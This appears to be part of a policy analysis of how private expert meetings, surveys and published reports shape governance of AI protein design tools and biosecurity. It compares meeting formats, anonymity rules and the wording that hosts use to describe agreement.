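Two officials from the same White House office attended the Johns Hopkins meeting in November, so the designers' views had at least one possible route into it. Outsiders cannot tell whether the same person attended both meetings, because the institute described its guests by type and did not name the official who came to Seattle.

The Seattle discussions led to a public statement of values and voluntary commitments on AI for protein design. The signatories promised, among other things, to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and, according to GeekWire, to review new models for safety before release. GeekWire compared the process to the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists drew up guidelines for early genetic engineering.

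More than 100 senior scientists from over 20 countries had signed the statement when the University of Washington announced it. By mid-March 2024 it had 154 signatories from 28 countries, according to Rosetta Commons' *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools* (2024), and the number later passed 170. Signatories from outside protein design included Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz, AI researcher Yann LeCun, and Raj Panjabi, who had been responsible for global health security at the White House.

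Any senior researcher in the field can sign, and the list of names is public. But signatories endorse a finished text, so the list shows how many scientists accept it and little about where they differ. The institute's invitation to senior researchers also leaves out many of the students and postdoctoral researchers who write the software.

The statement differs from the Johns Hopkins center's position. UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* reports that the signatories believe the benefits of AI in their field outweigh the risks. They want research to stay open, with limits on access only where a system presents "identified meaningful and unresolved risks". The center wanted the US government to keep highly capable models off the market until they had been thoroughly tested for pandemic risks, including by independent evaluators, and had adequate safeguards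 against any risks the tests revealed. The two positions do not directly conflict, because they concern different kinds of model, but they differ on whether restrictions should wait until someone has identified a risk. A meeting with both groups present could have examined whether design tools and chatbots need different rules.

### What Rosetta Commons heard from its members

The next round of discussions took place at Rosetta Commons, whose members come from more than 100 academic and private laboratories. According to Rosetta Commons (2024), its biosecurity fellowship, partly funded by Sentinel Bio, was meant to bring protein designers and policy experts together. Samuel Curtis, the first fellow, started in May 2024. He led a roundtable at the community's summer conference in August and a workshop at its European conference in Copenhagen in November.

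Unlike a think-tank meeting, these events took place at conferences that scientists were already attending for their own work. Curtis took the policy questions to them, so a researcher did not need to know anyone in Washington to take part.

The Copenhagen workshop also included a survey. Attendees could scan a code on the auditorium screen and answer a few questions anonymously in about two minutes. The organisers later shared the survey online with other Rosetta Commons members. Between 48 and 54 people answered each question, about three-quarters of them at the conference, so most respondents were European.

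Curtis and colleagues report that most respondents were at least moderately familiar with biosecurity and felt confident judging the risks of their own research. About half had come across a published article whose safety or security implications worried them. Their opinions varied widely on whether such concerns could ever justify limiting access to a design tool. Most did not find the reasons given for past restrictions credible.

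The survey is small, and people who chose to answer may care more about the subject than their colleagues do. Curtis and colleagues also note that many respondents may use design tools without building them. Respondents' confidence is also weak evidence of their competence. When asked how they had checked safety in their own work, some described checks on individual proteins, but nobody gave an example of assessing a whole model for risk. The survey is still useful because it records disagreement within the field, which a convener that invites only one or two protein designers could easily miss.

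The distrust of past restrictions is aimed at Google DeepMind, which withheld part of AlphaMissense, a tool that predicts the effects of genetic mutations, and cited safety. Some scientists doubted that safety was the only reason. Some also objected when *Nature* published AlphaFold 3 without its code. After an open letter of protest, a member of the company's staff said it would release the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, within six months. Critics thought this cast doubt on the original justification.

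Google DeepMind is also the only maker of a well-known protein design or prediction tool on both the Johns Hopkins list and the forum's public list. Its staff can explain how the company weighs the risks of a release. They are less likely than some of their academic colleagues to argue that companies use biosecurity as cover for commercial secrecy. That charge may be wrong, but officials should hear it before they adopt rules that limit access to tools.

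Protein designers at the August roundtable also broadly criticised using computing power to decide which models need oversight. Large amounts of computing power are a rough sign of a capable chatbot, but some small specialised biological models match or beat much larger ones, and one of the most effective of its kind takes minutes to train on a laptop. A computing threshold would therefore miss some capable models and catch others that pose little risk. This criticism applies directly to the executive order's rule, and it is a technical objection that a lawyer or a national security official would probably not raise.

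Curtis and three working scientists, one of them a doctoral student, set out these views in the December 2024 letter to the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The institute had asked for public comments. The director of Rosetta Commons endorsed the letter, but it was not an official position of the consortium, and Rosetta Commons (2025) repeated this when it summarised the letter for its members.

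### The Responsible Biodesign Workshop

In January 2025 the same community invited policy staff to an event in Washington. It began on the evening of 9 January with talks at the Rockefeller Foundation. Rosetta Commons' *Biodesign in Focus* describes the talks as a way to educate policy professionals. Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University gave a history of protein design. Michael Chungyoun, a doctoral student at Johns Hopkins, presented free teaching materials on AI for protein design, and Clara Schoeder of Leipzig University explained how her laboratory uses computational design in vaccine development.

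Officials therefore had a chance to learn how the tools work before they discussed how to govern them. The 2023 Johns Hopkins agenda had included half an hour on lessons from governing other new technologies, but no comparable talk on the science.

The workshop the next day opened with the community statement from Seattle, followed by four sessions on the state of biosecurity, the use of design tools against pandemics, rules for turning digital designs into physical molecules, and ways to put the statement's commitments into practice.

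Rosetta Commons gives the attendance as "~40 in-person and ~80 stakeholders", which is probably missing a word. It most likely means that about 40 people attended in person and about 80 joined online, though 80 could be the total. Either way, more people took part than at the Johns Hopkins meeting or the Washington roundtable that the Federation of American Scientists held that June.

In June 2025 Rivera and colleagues published the workshop's recommended actions, in three groups:

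- **Synthesis screening that can cope with AI.** Existing checks mostly compare DNA orders with known threats, so they may become less reliable as design tools produce proteins unlike those in nature. The December letter had called for more research on this, and had argued that a design can do no harm until someone makes the molecule.
- **A better assessment of the risks and benefits of design tools.** Protein designers had complained that policymakers had little evidence of how dangerous computational research actually is.
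- **Regular contact between scientists and policy staff.** Participants wanted places where the two groups could go on meeting after the workshop.

None of the three headings includes limits on the tools themselves, although better risk assessment could lead to them. The workshop's emphasis therefore differed from that of NTI's paper two months earlier, which included safeguards built into the tools and controls on access. Each group tended to favour measures that would burden its own members less. Protein designers would rather strengthen checks at DNA suppliers than restrict their software. This is partly self-interest, but their argument is also sound, because screening can stop a dangerous order whichever tool the customer used.

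The workshop was not the work of scientists alone. Its report has 12 authors, according to a page from a DNA company whose products they used, and at least five of them, counting Curtis, had jobs in policy, biosecurity or funding. The first author, Sebastian Rivera, held a science policy post at EBRC, the engineering biology consortium. The second, Moritz Hanke, is a fellow at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, according to his staff profile there. The others include Andrew Hebbeler of the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, Claire Qureshi of Sentinel Bio, and laboratory scientists such as Jeffrey Gray and Anthony Gitter.

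This mixture probably helped turn a day's discussion into advice officials could use. It also means outsiders cannot treat the recommendations as the unfiltered opinion of protein designers, which the letter and the survey come closer to representing.

### Invitation by acquaintance

Hosts rarely explain how they choose their guests, so most of the evidence comes from the names of those who attended. A convener usually has a few months to find people who understand the subject, can spare the time and will keep the meeting confidential. The easiest method is to start with people it already knows and ask them to suggest others. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security described a similar approach in its 2023 report. It planned to contact the participants again in 2024, along with other "key stakeholders", and ask for their views on its new projects. People who attended the November meeting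 were therefore better placed to influence what followed.

The same people appear on several lists:

- Sella Nevo of RAND attended the Johns Hopkins meeting and is a named member of NTI's forum.
- Hebbeler and Qureshi are also named forum members, and both helped to write the report on the Responsible Biodesign Workshop.
- Gray, the director of Rosetta Commons, runs a laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, where Curtis was a visiting scholar and Hanke's center is based.

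In EBRC's later paper, *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, Rivera and Mackelprang (2025) thank ten people for informal interviews that influenced their recommendations. The ten include Curtis, Bryce Johnson, who had helped to write the December letter, and Sarah Carter, who was the lead author of NTI's paper on safeguards for design tools.

Such overlap is hard to avoid in a field where few people know both AI and biology, and it has advantages. Curtis and Carter could tell Rivera about two quite different approaches to the same problem. People who know each other can also pick up a discussion where they left off. But an official who hears the same view at three meetings may think three separate groups agree, when the same person attended all three.

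Inviting people through acquaintance tends to miss researchers who have no policy contacts. In their letter, Curtis and colleagues say that scientists in universities and companies often lack the time, money, incentives or interest to do policy work. A professor's career depends on papers and grants, and a trip to Washington helps with neither. Nonprofits can speak for science in their place, but Curtis and colleagues warn that nonprofits' perspectives "may not adequately represent those of active researchers in the field". The warning comes from people with an interest in being consulted, but the Johns Hopkins list supports it. The host, RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience together had 12 people there, three times as many as all the universities.

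Junior researchers are also easy to overlook, because hosts that search for recognised experts tend to find people at the top of an organisation, who may no longer use the tools themselves. The Rosetta Commons events did better than most, since a doctoral student helped write the letter and another spoke in Washington.

Smaller developers of biological AI are another gap. The Arc Institute, a research institute, and EvolutionaryScale, a company, had removed some viral data from the training sets of biological models as a precaution, according to Curtis and colleagues. They could tell other developers how much this reduced their models' performance and whether it was worth doing. Neither is among the forum's named members, though either could be an anonymous member or in a working group.

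Who is invited also depends on geography. The workshop that RAND and NTI held in Paris in February 2025 drew people from what Attal-Juncqua and colleagues call "advanced industrial economies". NTI's forum shows that a host can find members elsewhere, but this takes deliberate effort because a Washington think tank's existing contacts are mostly in Washington.

Personal networks, like grants, probably favour people who already think the problem is serious. The survey suggests that doubts about restrictions are not rare among protein designers, and some respondents worried that safety measures would hold back their research.

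### The case for small, trusted groups

Conveners have good reasons to keep meetings small. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wanted a "candid and action-oriented" exchange on whether particular legal requirements would work. Its three group discussions took just over three hours in total, so equal speaking time would have given each of the 51 participants less than four minutes. Every extra guest makes it harder to develop an argument or answer an objection.

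Trust matters because developers and biosecurity specialists each have information the other needs. A company that finds a weakness in its model may be willing to describe it to a few people it knows, but not to a large audience that might include competitors or journalists. The center proposed a permanent forum where companies, government and outside experts could share safety test results, and such a forum could hardly be open to everyone.

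Some of what people would say there could also be dangerous. A detailed account of how a model failed a safety test, for example, might be an information hazard, the term biosecurity specialists use for true information whose spread could help someone cause harm. Protein designers accept that this risk exists in their own field. When they recommended public competitions to improve synthesis screening, they added that organisers might have to take care with the test data.

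NTI also argues that small working groups followed by a discussion among the full membership keep the forum's recommendations focused while giving them international weight. The option to remain anonymous may also allow some members to take part who otherwise couldn't, since an official or a company scientist may need an employer's permission to appear on a public list.

These arguments justify a limit on numbers and some control over who comes, but not any particular selection. The Johns Hopkins center had seven of its own staff at the meeting, so it could have added two or three protein designers, or people from DNA companies, without making the group much larger. Most of its questions also did not require secret information. For example, experts can discuss in public whether Congress should change the law on liability.

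A host can also consult widely before inviting a small group. Curtis and his co-authors gathered a range of opinion for the December letter through conference discussions and a survey. The letter recommended that government combine short surveys of many scientists with longer interviews of a few. It also suggested properly paid places on advisory committees, and policy fellowships that suit a scientist's career. These measures would cost money, but less than a specialist meeting that reaches the wrong conclusion about how the technology works.

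Protein designers have had more influence through a formal study. Lynda Stuart, who led the Institute for Protein Design when it held the Seattle summit, later co-chaired the National Academies study on AI and the life sciences, which the Department of Defense had requested. The Institute for Protein Design says that more than 1,800 experts informed the study. Few private hosts could consult that many people, but such a study takes far longer to arrange than a meeting, so officials who need quicker advice still depend on whom the meeting organizers know. Rosetta Commons has tried to make its members easier to find by advertising in June 2025 for a second biosecurity fellow, who would choose their own agenda (Rosetta Commons, 2025).

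## What the Chatham House Rule and the meeting format do to the discussion

Hosts need guests to speak openly in front of officials, competitors and sometimes their own funders, so most private hosts promise not to attribute remarks. The format they choose, such as a guided discussion or a simulated crisis, affects what people discuss and which assumptions they get no chance to question.

### Why hosts promise anonymity

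Officials have the clearest need for the Chatham House Rule. If a member of the National Security Council said in public that a rule on AI might not work, companies could take this as a sign that the White House was about to drop it. In private, the same person can try out an idea or admit that the office has no settled view. Resources for the Future says participants in its own events can also find out where other organisations stand, adjust their own positions and "learn about an issue without attracting attention". It thinks the Rule is perhaps most useful to groups that want to depart from their usual allies' position.

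An AI company that publicly describes a failed safety test gives customers, regulators and rivals something to use against it. Anonymity under the Chatham House Rule helps more with customers and regulators than with rivals, because everyone present may use what they hear. NTI noted in its plan for the AIxBio Global Forum that developers may regard their methods of safeguarding a model as intellectual property, and a rival at the meeting could copy those methods.

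The Rule should make it easier for grant-funded scientists and analysts to disagree with a funder. The nuclear-policy analysts who spoke to Egeland and Pelopidas softened their arguments for fear of losing donors, and anonymity should ease that fear when the donor is absent. But funders attend some of these meetings. Claire Qureshi of Sentinel Bio, for example, is a named member of NTI's forum. A grantee who thinks the field exaggerates the danger would have to say so in front of her, and the Rule would hide the speaker's identity only from people outside the room.

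### What anonymity costs

Readers cannot trace an anonymous claim to the speaker's evidence or interests. In February 2025, NTI ran a simulated crisis with 14 participants at the Munich Security Conference. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey et al., 2025) reports that several participants saw the DNA synthesis industry as a valuable model of a technical community setting its own safety standards. Two participants, chief executive Emily LeProust and James Diggans, worked for the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience. The paper names everyone who took part but does not attribute remarks to speakers, so readers cannot tell whether the praise came from the Twist employees, who were well informed but had an obvious interest, or from someone such as a counterterrorism specialist, who would be more independent but probably less well informed.

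Outsiders also cannot reply to an anonymous speaker. A protein designer who reads that "several participants" held some view of academic research cannot ask them what they meant. In contrast, the National Academies' workshop proceedings, *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), records an exchange between named participants. Richard Sever of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Press asked Diggans and another speaker how far experts had disagreed about particular risks. Any reader can dispute their answers, knowing who gave them.

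Diggans and the other speaker, Nick Sofroniew of the protein-model company EvolutionaryScale, were fairly frank. Diggans described a project with Microsoft that had found weaknesses in how DNA suppliers screen orders, and Sofroniew explained what his company had lost by removing data from a model. So companies sometimes admit problems on the record. But both speakers had chosen what to disclose, and Diggans's findings had gone through a long review before publication, so an official who needs to hear about a weakness earlier may still need a private meeting.

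### Evidence from the Federal Reserve

Anonymity may also make speakers less careful, because nobody outside will know who made a weak argument. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, measured both effects in a committee whose private discussions unexpectedly became public.

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets interest rates for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. From the 1970s, staff taped its meetings to help them write the minutes, and members believed that staff later erased the tapes. In October 1993, when the committee was under pressure from Congress, most members learned that the archives held nearly verbatim transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish them after five years, and later agreed to do the same for all future meetings. Alan Greenspan, the chairman, had warned Congress that publication could reduce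 the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

Members had neither chosen nor expected the change, so differences in how they spoke before and after it may be due to the loss of privacy. Hansen and colleagues compared the four years before the change with the four years after. They counted each member's words, statements, questions and numbers, and used a statistical model to sort the text into 40 topics. From the topics they measured how wide a range each member covered and how closely each followed colleagues, and estimated how likely each was to avoid disagreeing with Greenspan.

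Meetings had two main parts. In the first, members gave their views of the economy, which they had prepared over several weeks. In the second, Greenspan said what he wanted to do about interest rates and the others responded.

The table shows what changed in the second part. The last column compares a newcomer with a colleague who had 20 more years at the Federal Reserve. Newcomers have more of a reputation to build, so publicity should affect them most. All figures are percentages of the average before the change.

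| Policy discussion | Average change, all members | Extra change for a newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Words | +30% | +17% (not statistically significant) |
| Statements | −16% | −34% |
| Questions | −29% | −52% |
| Numbers mentioned | +45% | +78% |
| Estimated chance of not dissenting | −1% (not statistically significant) | +3.5% |

People spoke at greater length but less often, and asked far fewer questions, as if reading from a script. Greenspan's fear was partly justified. The averages alone are weak evidence, because the economy changed over the same years and staff began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993, which may have removed short interjections. The comparison with newcomers is stronger evidence, because those changes should have affected everyone at a meeting.

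Publicity seems to have improved the first part of the meeting. Newcomers used more numbers than before, relative to experienced colleagues, and covered a wider range of topics. Hansen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that newcomers prepared better because they knew outsiders would eventually read their remarks.

To weigh the two effects, they measured influence as how much the topics one member raised came up later in what others said. After 1993, newcomers gained influence over the committee and over Greenspan. The gain from one meeting to the next was between about 1% and 12%, depending on the measure. They conclude that the benefit of better preparation was at least as large as the harm from conformity, but do not claim that US monetary policy improved.

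The results mostly held up in further tests. When Hansen and colleagues repeated the analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990, they found almost no effects. The finding on dissent is less secure, because it lost statistical significance when they used 70 topics, and a more direct measure from an earlier study showed no clear difference between newcomers and others. The measure of influence is also limited, since colleagues may take up a topic without accepting the argument.

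### What this suggests for biosecurity meetings

The study partly supports conveners' use of the Chatham House Rule. People debate less freely when they expect outsiders to read their words, and those with the least standing change their behavior most. In a biosecurity meeting, those people would probably be the doctoral students and junior researchers who actually use the tools.

But a guest who expects the meeting to produce only an anonymous summary has less reason to check figures beforehand, and officials may then act on unchecked figures.

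The comparison with the FOMC is loose. FOMC members serve together for years, have staff to brief them and take decisions that move markets. Most guests at a biosecurity meeting come for a day and make no decisions, so they may have less to lose by speaking openly and less time to prepare. Repeating the Federal Reserve study on biosecurity meetings would require a full record of who said what. Resources for the Future records its confidential meetings only to help with notes, and the notes leave out speakers' names, so they could not be used for such a study.

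Anonymity also leaves some of the pressure to conform in place, because the guests who might judge a dissenter harshly, or leave that person off the next invitation list, are in the room and know who spoke. Hansen and colleagues cite theoretical work by Scharfstein and Stein showing that people unsure of their own expertise tend to follow the group because they do not want to be the only one who was wrong. Few people know both AI and biology, so most guests at these meetings are unsure about half of the subject. A virologist may accept what AI engineers say about the next generation of models, and the engineers may accept what the virologist says about laboratory work. A host that invites people who already share its concern makes this worse, because few of them will raise the first objection.

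Hansen and colleagues recommend a compromise that the Bank of England uses. The committee that sets British interest rates debates freely on the first day of its meeting, and its members read prepared statements on the second. In 2015 the Bank decided to publish transcripts of the second day with an eight-year delay and to keep the first day private. A biosecurity host could do something similar by asking each guest for a short signed paper and keeping the discussion anonymous. The Federation of American Scientists came fairly close when it published signed background papers for its Washington roundtable, but the Federation and its funder had written them. An eight-year delay would make the papers useless as advice on AI models, so they would have to appear with the report.

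### The Paris workshop

RAND and NTI ran their Paris workshop as a guided discussion, and the experts filled in questionnaires before it. Answering alone should reduce the pressure to conform, because participants give their opinions before they know what the others think. It also makes them think about the subject in advance. An organiser can use the answers to find where people disagree and spend more time on those points. However, the organiser also writes the questions, which limits what the answers can reveal.

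According to NTI, the two hosts had set three aims in advance: a shared framework for the thresholds at which AI development poses "unacceptable biological risks", a research agenda for technical safeguards, and ways for AI safety institutes to work together. These institutes are government bodies that test advanced models. The aims rested on the assumptions that such thresholds exist and that safeguards are worth developing, so a guest who doubted either would have had to object to the meeting's agenda.

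Participants seem to have worked around some of this disagreement with "if-then" rules, which Attal-Juncqua and colleagues list first among the results. Under such a rule, the developer or government takes a step agreed in advance if a model passes a defined test of dangerous ability. People who disagree about how dangerous today's models are can still agree on what to do if one passes the test. Participants also wanted people to move from broad hypothetical scenarios to specific, measurable indicators. NTI reports that they stressed the importance of experts agreeing on "red lines", which suggests that they had not yet agreed where to draw them.

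The workshop was less useful for choosing between measures. Attal-Juncqua and colleagues summarise eight proposed actions, including international standards, closer coordination between agencies, better communication about risk and a "responsible innovation" approach. Hardly anyone would oppose these, and the summary does not rank them, so an official who could fund only two would not know which to choose.

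Both hosts attribute most points only to "participants". Attal-Juncqua and colleagues, for example, report that participants found the partnership between RAND and NTI valuable, which is hard to assess without knowing who said it. NTI is more informative when it reports that experts from AI safety institutes wanted a joint research agenda and thought outside experts could help with it. This tells readers that the view came from people who would have to do the work, without identifying anyone. Hosts could use such descriptions more often, as long as the group is large enough to keep individuals anonymous.

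### The Munich exercise

NTI's event in Munich the same month was a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through a fictional crisis as it develops. It was the fifth NTI had held with the Munich Security Conference, a yearly meeting on international security. Open Philanthropy paid for it.

The organisers divided the story into three "moves". In the first, an unusual virus broke out in the fictional country of Ankovia, and scientists suspected it had been engineered. In the second, investigators traced it to a well-funded extremist group that had used biological design tools. By the third, a year later, more than 850 million people had caught the virus and about 60 million had died. The participants now became members of an international commission that had to recommend how to prevent the misuse of design tools.

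A story like this makes people think about particular steps. In Munich, participants discussed the point at which a computer design becomes a physical order for DNA, equipment and laboratory space, and suggested watching supply chains and financial transactions as well as software. One participant argued that AI would help non-state groups more in attack and governments more in defence. Others said physical materials and practical skill would remain obstacles whatever AI could do.

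The organisers also asked participants to consider how well six possible measures would work, how feasible they were and how much they might hold back science. For each measure, participants then recommended adopting it, rejecting it or studying it further.

| Measure | Effectiveness | Feasibility | General response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed access to design tools | Moderate to high | Feasible | Most promising option |
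| Incentives, such as grants that require safety measures | – | Better at national level | Supported |
| Screening built into the tools | Medium to high | Medium | Valuable, but the technology is immature |
| Codes of conduct | Doubtful against determined attackers | Easy | Some feared "security theater" |
| Legal penalties and sanctions | Disputed | Doubtful at international level | Most controversial |
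| Limits on training data | Disputed | Low | Most wanted to reject it or study it only in limited cases |

Officials can use this more easily than the Paris list, because participants had to make choices and the account shows where they disagreed. Severance and colleagues quote one person's opinion that current screening tools "aren't very good".

The weakness of the exercise was that its scenario assumed a successful attack aided by AI, so nobody could usefully argue within it that AI made little difference. The co-chairs, Ernest Moniz of NTI and Wolfgang Ischinger of the conference's foundation, wrote that they wanted a more balanced discussion than the popular debate between AI enthusiasts and pessimists, but a scenario with 60 million deaths was poorly suited to producing one.

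Severance and colleagues' first finding was that the scenario was "plausible". Participants said that it was realistic given current and expected technology, though several described it as the kind of event that people assume to be improbable. The exercise did not ask for a probability, and experts who agree that something could happen can still differ enormously on how likely it is. Staff at the consulting firm Deloitte built a detailed model of the epidemic, but it calculated how an existing virus would spread, not how likely the group in the scenario was to make one. The Livermore participants were more sceptical about small apocalyptic groups. The group in the scenario was better funded and had trained virologists, so both opinions can be right, but an official who read only the Munich account would miss the doubts.

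The report also records that no participant favoured waiting to see what happened. This probably reflects who was invited as well as the scenario. Two of the 14, Joan Rohlfing and Elizabeth Cameron, had held senior roles at NTI, and others came from security institutes and health organisations. The list includes no one from a leading chatbot developer or a protein design laboratory. Participants nevertheless agreed that the developers of biological AI models should lead in setting their own standards.

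A developer could have helped with the discussion of training data. At the National Academies workshop, Sofroniew said that EvolutionaryScale had left millions of viral sequences out of the training data for its model ESM-3. The model remained largely as useful as before but became worse at some tasks that involve viruses, which matters to people who develop vaccines. This firsthand evidence of the drawbacks of excluding data came from a public meeting, so anyone can check it against the company's published work.

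Sofroniew's experience also suggests that the wording of a question affects how readily experts agree. His company asked outside reviewers to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks, and they agreed fairly easily, which he thought might be because of the wording. A company benefits when reviewers ignore distant risks, but an exercise that asks experts to imagine the worst can just as easily bias them the other way.

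### Information hazards

Some hosts keep discussions private because the content could be dangerous. The Chatham House Rule protects speakers' identities but does not stop hazardous details from spreading, so these hosts have to keep such details out of the meeting or hold it off the record, as Chatham House sometimes does.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, issued *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* in March 2025. The paper offers a way to decide what can be made public about tests of whether AI models could help someone cause biological harm.

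| Who receives it | What they receive |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question, general methods, who took part, main findings and the study's limits |
| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, researchers and other developers | Full descriptions of the threat, detailed methods and detailed analysis |
| Only those responsible for fixing the problem | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data and private datasets |

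The Frontier Model Forum accepts that publishing more builds public trust and lets other researchers repeat a test. It weighs these benefits against information hazards and "attention hazards", the danger that a report will alert malicious people to a possibility they had not considered. Developers can tell more people about a weakness once they have fixed it, or after a set time, such as 12 months.

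The proposal is broadly sensible, but companies could use it to hide bad news. Some experts told the forum that a developer should disclose more when it claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, so that others can check the claim. If a model crosses a danger threshold, researchers may publish little more than the overall level of risk. There is a good security reason for this, but the public would then see the most evidence about the safest models. Officials would need access to at least the second tier to judge the riskier models.

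Disagreement also tends to produce more secrecy. Many experts wanted developers to publish how they had enhanced a model before testing it, for example by giving it extra tools, but the forum found too little consensus and left most of that information to trusted networks. Diggans described a similar pattern in the review of his study with Microsoft. Reviewers' opinions varied with their tolerance of risk, and the most cautious had outsized influence because the team removed material until everyone was satisfied. He called for "more formal norms around how we draw lines". One worried guest at a meeting could likewise limit what the host publishes.

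Commercial secrecy makes it harder to tell which caution is justified. The Frontier Model Forum's member companies helped to write the tiers, and the forum cites both safety and ownership as reasons for withholding some methods and training data. NTI acknowledged that details of a safeguard could be both intellectual property and an information hazard. Outsiders who are told only that something is "sensitive" cannot tell which reason applies.

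SecureBio, an organisation that assesses AI models for biological risk, has rules that deal with part of this problem. It withholds hazardous material and protected intellectual property but says whether the omissions affect its conclusions. It does not let AI developers remove findings that make them look bad. A convener could adopt both rules without much difficulty.

Somebody also has to decide who belongs to a trusted network. In its *Response to AISI Chem-Bio AI Model RFI* (2024), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security urged the US AI Safety Institute to set up an information-sharing forum, an idea from the center's 2023 report. A government body would then run the forum, and its choice of members might be easier to question than a private host's. University protein designers would need places in the forum too.

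Few of the subjects at the Paris and Munich meetings were hazardous in this sense. Experts can discuss thresholds, incentives and codes of conduct in public without helping an attacker. NTI published the Munich scenario in some detail, including the kinds of design tool that the fictional group used, but did not say who had argued for which measure. This anonymity protects the speakers, and NTI could have asked them whether they were willing to be quoted by name.

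## How a private discussion becomes a published report

After a private meeting, a writer, usually one of the host's staff, condenses several hours of discussion into a few pages. The writer decides which remarks to keep, how many people to credit with each view, and which views to turn into recommendations. Most officials and scientists did not attend, so they know the discussion only through the report.

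### What each kind of report commits people to

A meeting summary represents only the host's views, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security made clear in its 2023 report. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) published its roundtable's policy options with a similar note that including them "does not imply endorsement by any participants". Disclaimers like these let a company or an agency send staff without appearing to support a new law, and let the host take a clear position without negotiating it with 50 people. But an official who reads the recommendations learns what the host thinks, and the host could have written much of that without holding a meeting.

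A signed statement commits each signatory to the whole text. Because signatories can ask for changes or refuse to sign, the result tends to be wording that all of them can accept. In 2025, more than 35 experts backed a statement that came out of NTI's AIxBio Global Forum. According to NTI, they called on governments, industry, scientists and funders to act on the biosecurity risks of AI in the life sciences. Officials can see from the names that the signatories agree on some points, but not where they differ, how many experts NTI approached or whether anyone declined. Government staff often cannot sign at all, which is why many of the officials at Bellagio stayed anonymous.

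A report with named authors commits only those people, but they are responsible for every sentence, and critics know whom to answer. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) has five authors from several institutions, four of whom had attended the Johns Hopkins meeting the year before. An article like this can bring ideas from a private meeting into public debate, though readers cannot tell which ideas began there. The report on the Responsible Biodesign Workshop was openly about a meeting. Its 12 authors worked for different organisations, so no single host could easily have controlled the wording.

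Named authors can still seem to speak for more people than they do. In April 2026, more than 100 experts met at the Asilomar conference grounds in California to discuss AI and nuclear and biological weapons. Two months later, Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) published their own argument, *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, with a photograph of the gathering. The call for governance to change comes from the five authors, and the other experts may or may not agree with it.

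The proceedings of National Academies workshops name the speakers, and each speaker is responsible only for their own remarks. In the 2025 proceedings on computational biology, for example, only the speaker from the data repository Dryad is responsible for the claim that its staff check every submission for sensitive data. The National Academies explain in a standard notice, which also appears in their *Planning for Long-Term Use of Biomedical Data*, that opinions in proceedings are those of the individual participants, and that neither the other participants nor the Academies endorse them.

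| Output | Example | Who answers for the text | What readers cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convener's summary | Johns Hopkins center, 2023 | The host | Who agreed or objected |
| Signed statement | NTI's forum, 2025 | Every signatory | Where signatories differ, and who declined |
| Report with named authors | Pannu and colleagues, 2024 | The authors | What the authors owe to private meetings |
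| Proceedings with named speakers | National Academies, 2025 | Each speaker, for his or her own remarks | What speakers would have said in private |

### How hosts describe agreement

The Johns Hopkins center avoided claiming its guests' support. It wrote "CHS judges" and "CHS believes", and reported almost nothing that anyone said. Readers learn that the discussion was mainly about US policy and that people recognised that a global approach would eventually be needed, but not whether staff of the six AI companies accepted mandatory testing. The subtitle is less careful. It offers "Key Takeaways and Action Items" from a meeting with industry, government and nonprofits, so an official who skipped the disclaimer could easily conclude that all three had agreed.

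The center also published its agenda, so readers can compare the questions with the conclusions. The agenda had left open whether the law needed new forms of liability. In its takeaways, the center urged Congress to write a liability law with a standard of care, protection for companies that behaved responsibly, and possibly a clause overriding state laws. It was more cautious about limits on training data and model access, which it wanted the government to evaluate first.

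The center had also asked about export controls, control of computing power, fines and a mandatory pause in development, but its takeaways recommend none of them. The guests may have rejected these measures, the center may have thought them impractical, or the discussion may have run out of time. An official considering a pause would draw different conclusions from each explanation.

FAS told its readers much more about the discussion, but its descriptions of agreement are hard to interpret. It wrote that participants "broadly agreed" that advances in biology and AI are reshaping biological risk. A sceptic could agree with that, since it doesn't specify how large the change is or how likely an attack is. FAS attributed more specific claims to "several" people, such as that chatbots can make biological knowledge easier to use. There were over 50 guests, so "several" could mean four people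 or fifteen.

Agreement also seems stronger in the executive summary than in the detailed findings. In one finding, "several attendees gravitated towards" layered defences, a set of safeguards at different points so that one can catch what another misses. In the executive summary, "experts converged" on them. The executive summary describes "many participants" as confident that useful action is possible now, and the conclusion drops the word "many". FAS probably did not intend to exaggerate, because writers tend to drop qualifiers when they shorten a text, and another finding mentions convergence on layered defences. But busy officials are most likely to read the summary and the conclusion.

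RAND's report on the Paris workshop of February 2025 went further in attributing recommendations to participants. Under the heading "Recommendations", Attal-Juncqua and colleagues wrote that participants "recommended" measurable indicators and "called for" shared methods of testing. A participant who had argued against either proposal would appear to have supported it.

Headlines can also be stronger than the work they announce. In the summary of its spring 2026 review of technical advances, NTI described "steady, incremental progress" in AI tools for biology. But it headlined a post about the same review with the claim that accelerating capabilities "require urgent oversight". NTI explained that small advances add up to a significant trend, which may be right, but someone who saw only the headline would not know that the advances had been small.

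Hosts could fix much of this with a short anonymous survey like the one at the protein designers' Copenhagen workshop. A host that ran one at the end of a meeting could report that, say, 31 of 50 guests supported managed access and 12 opposed it, without identifying anyone.

### How long publication takes

| Meeting | Held | Published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins center | 29 November 2023 | December 2023 | Under three weeks |
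| Livermore laboratory (Buchanan and colleagues) | 18–19 March 2026 | April 2026 | Two to six weeks |
| Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense | 4 June 2026 | 7 July 2026 | Nearly five weeks |
| Asilomar (Herzog and colleagues) | April 2026 | 18 June 2026 | Seven to eleven weeks |
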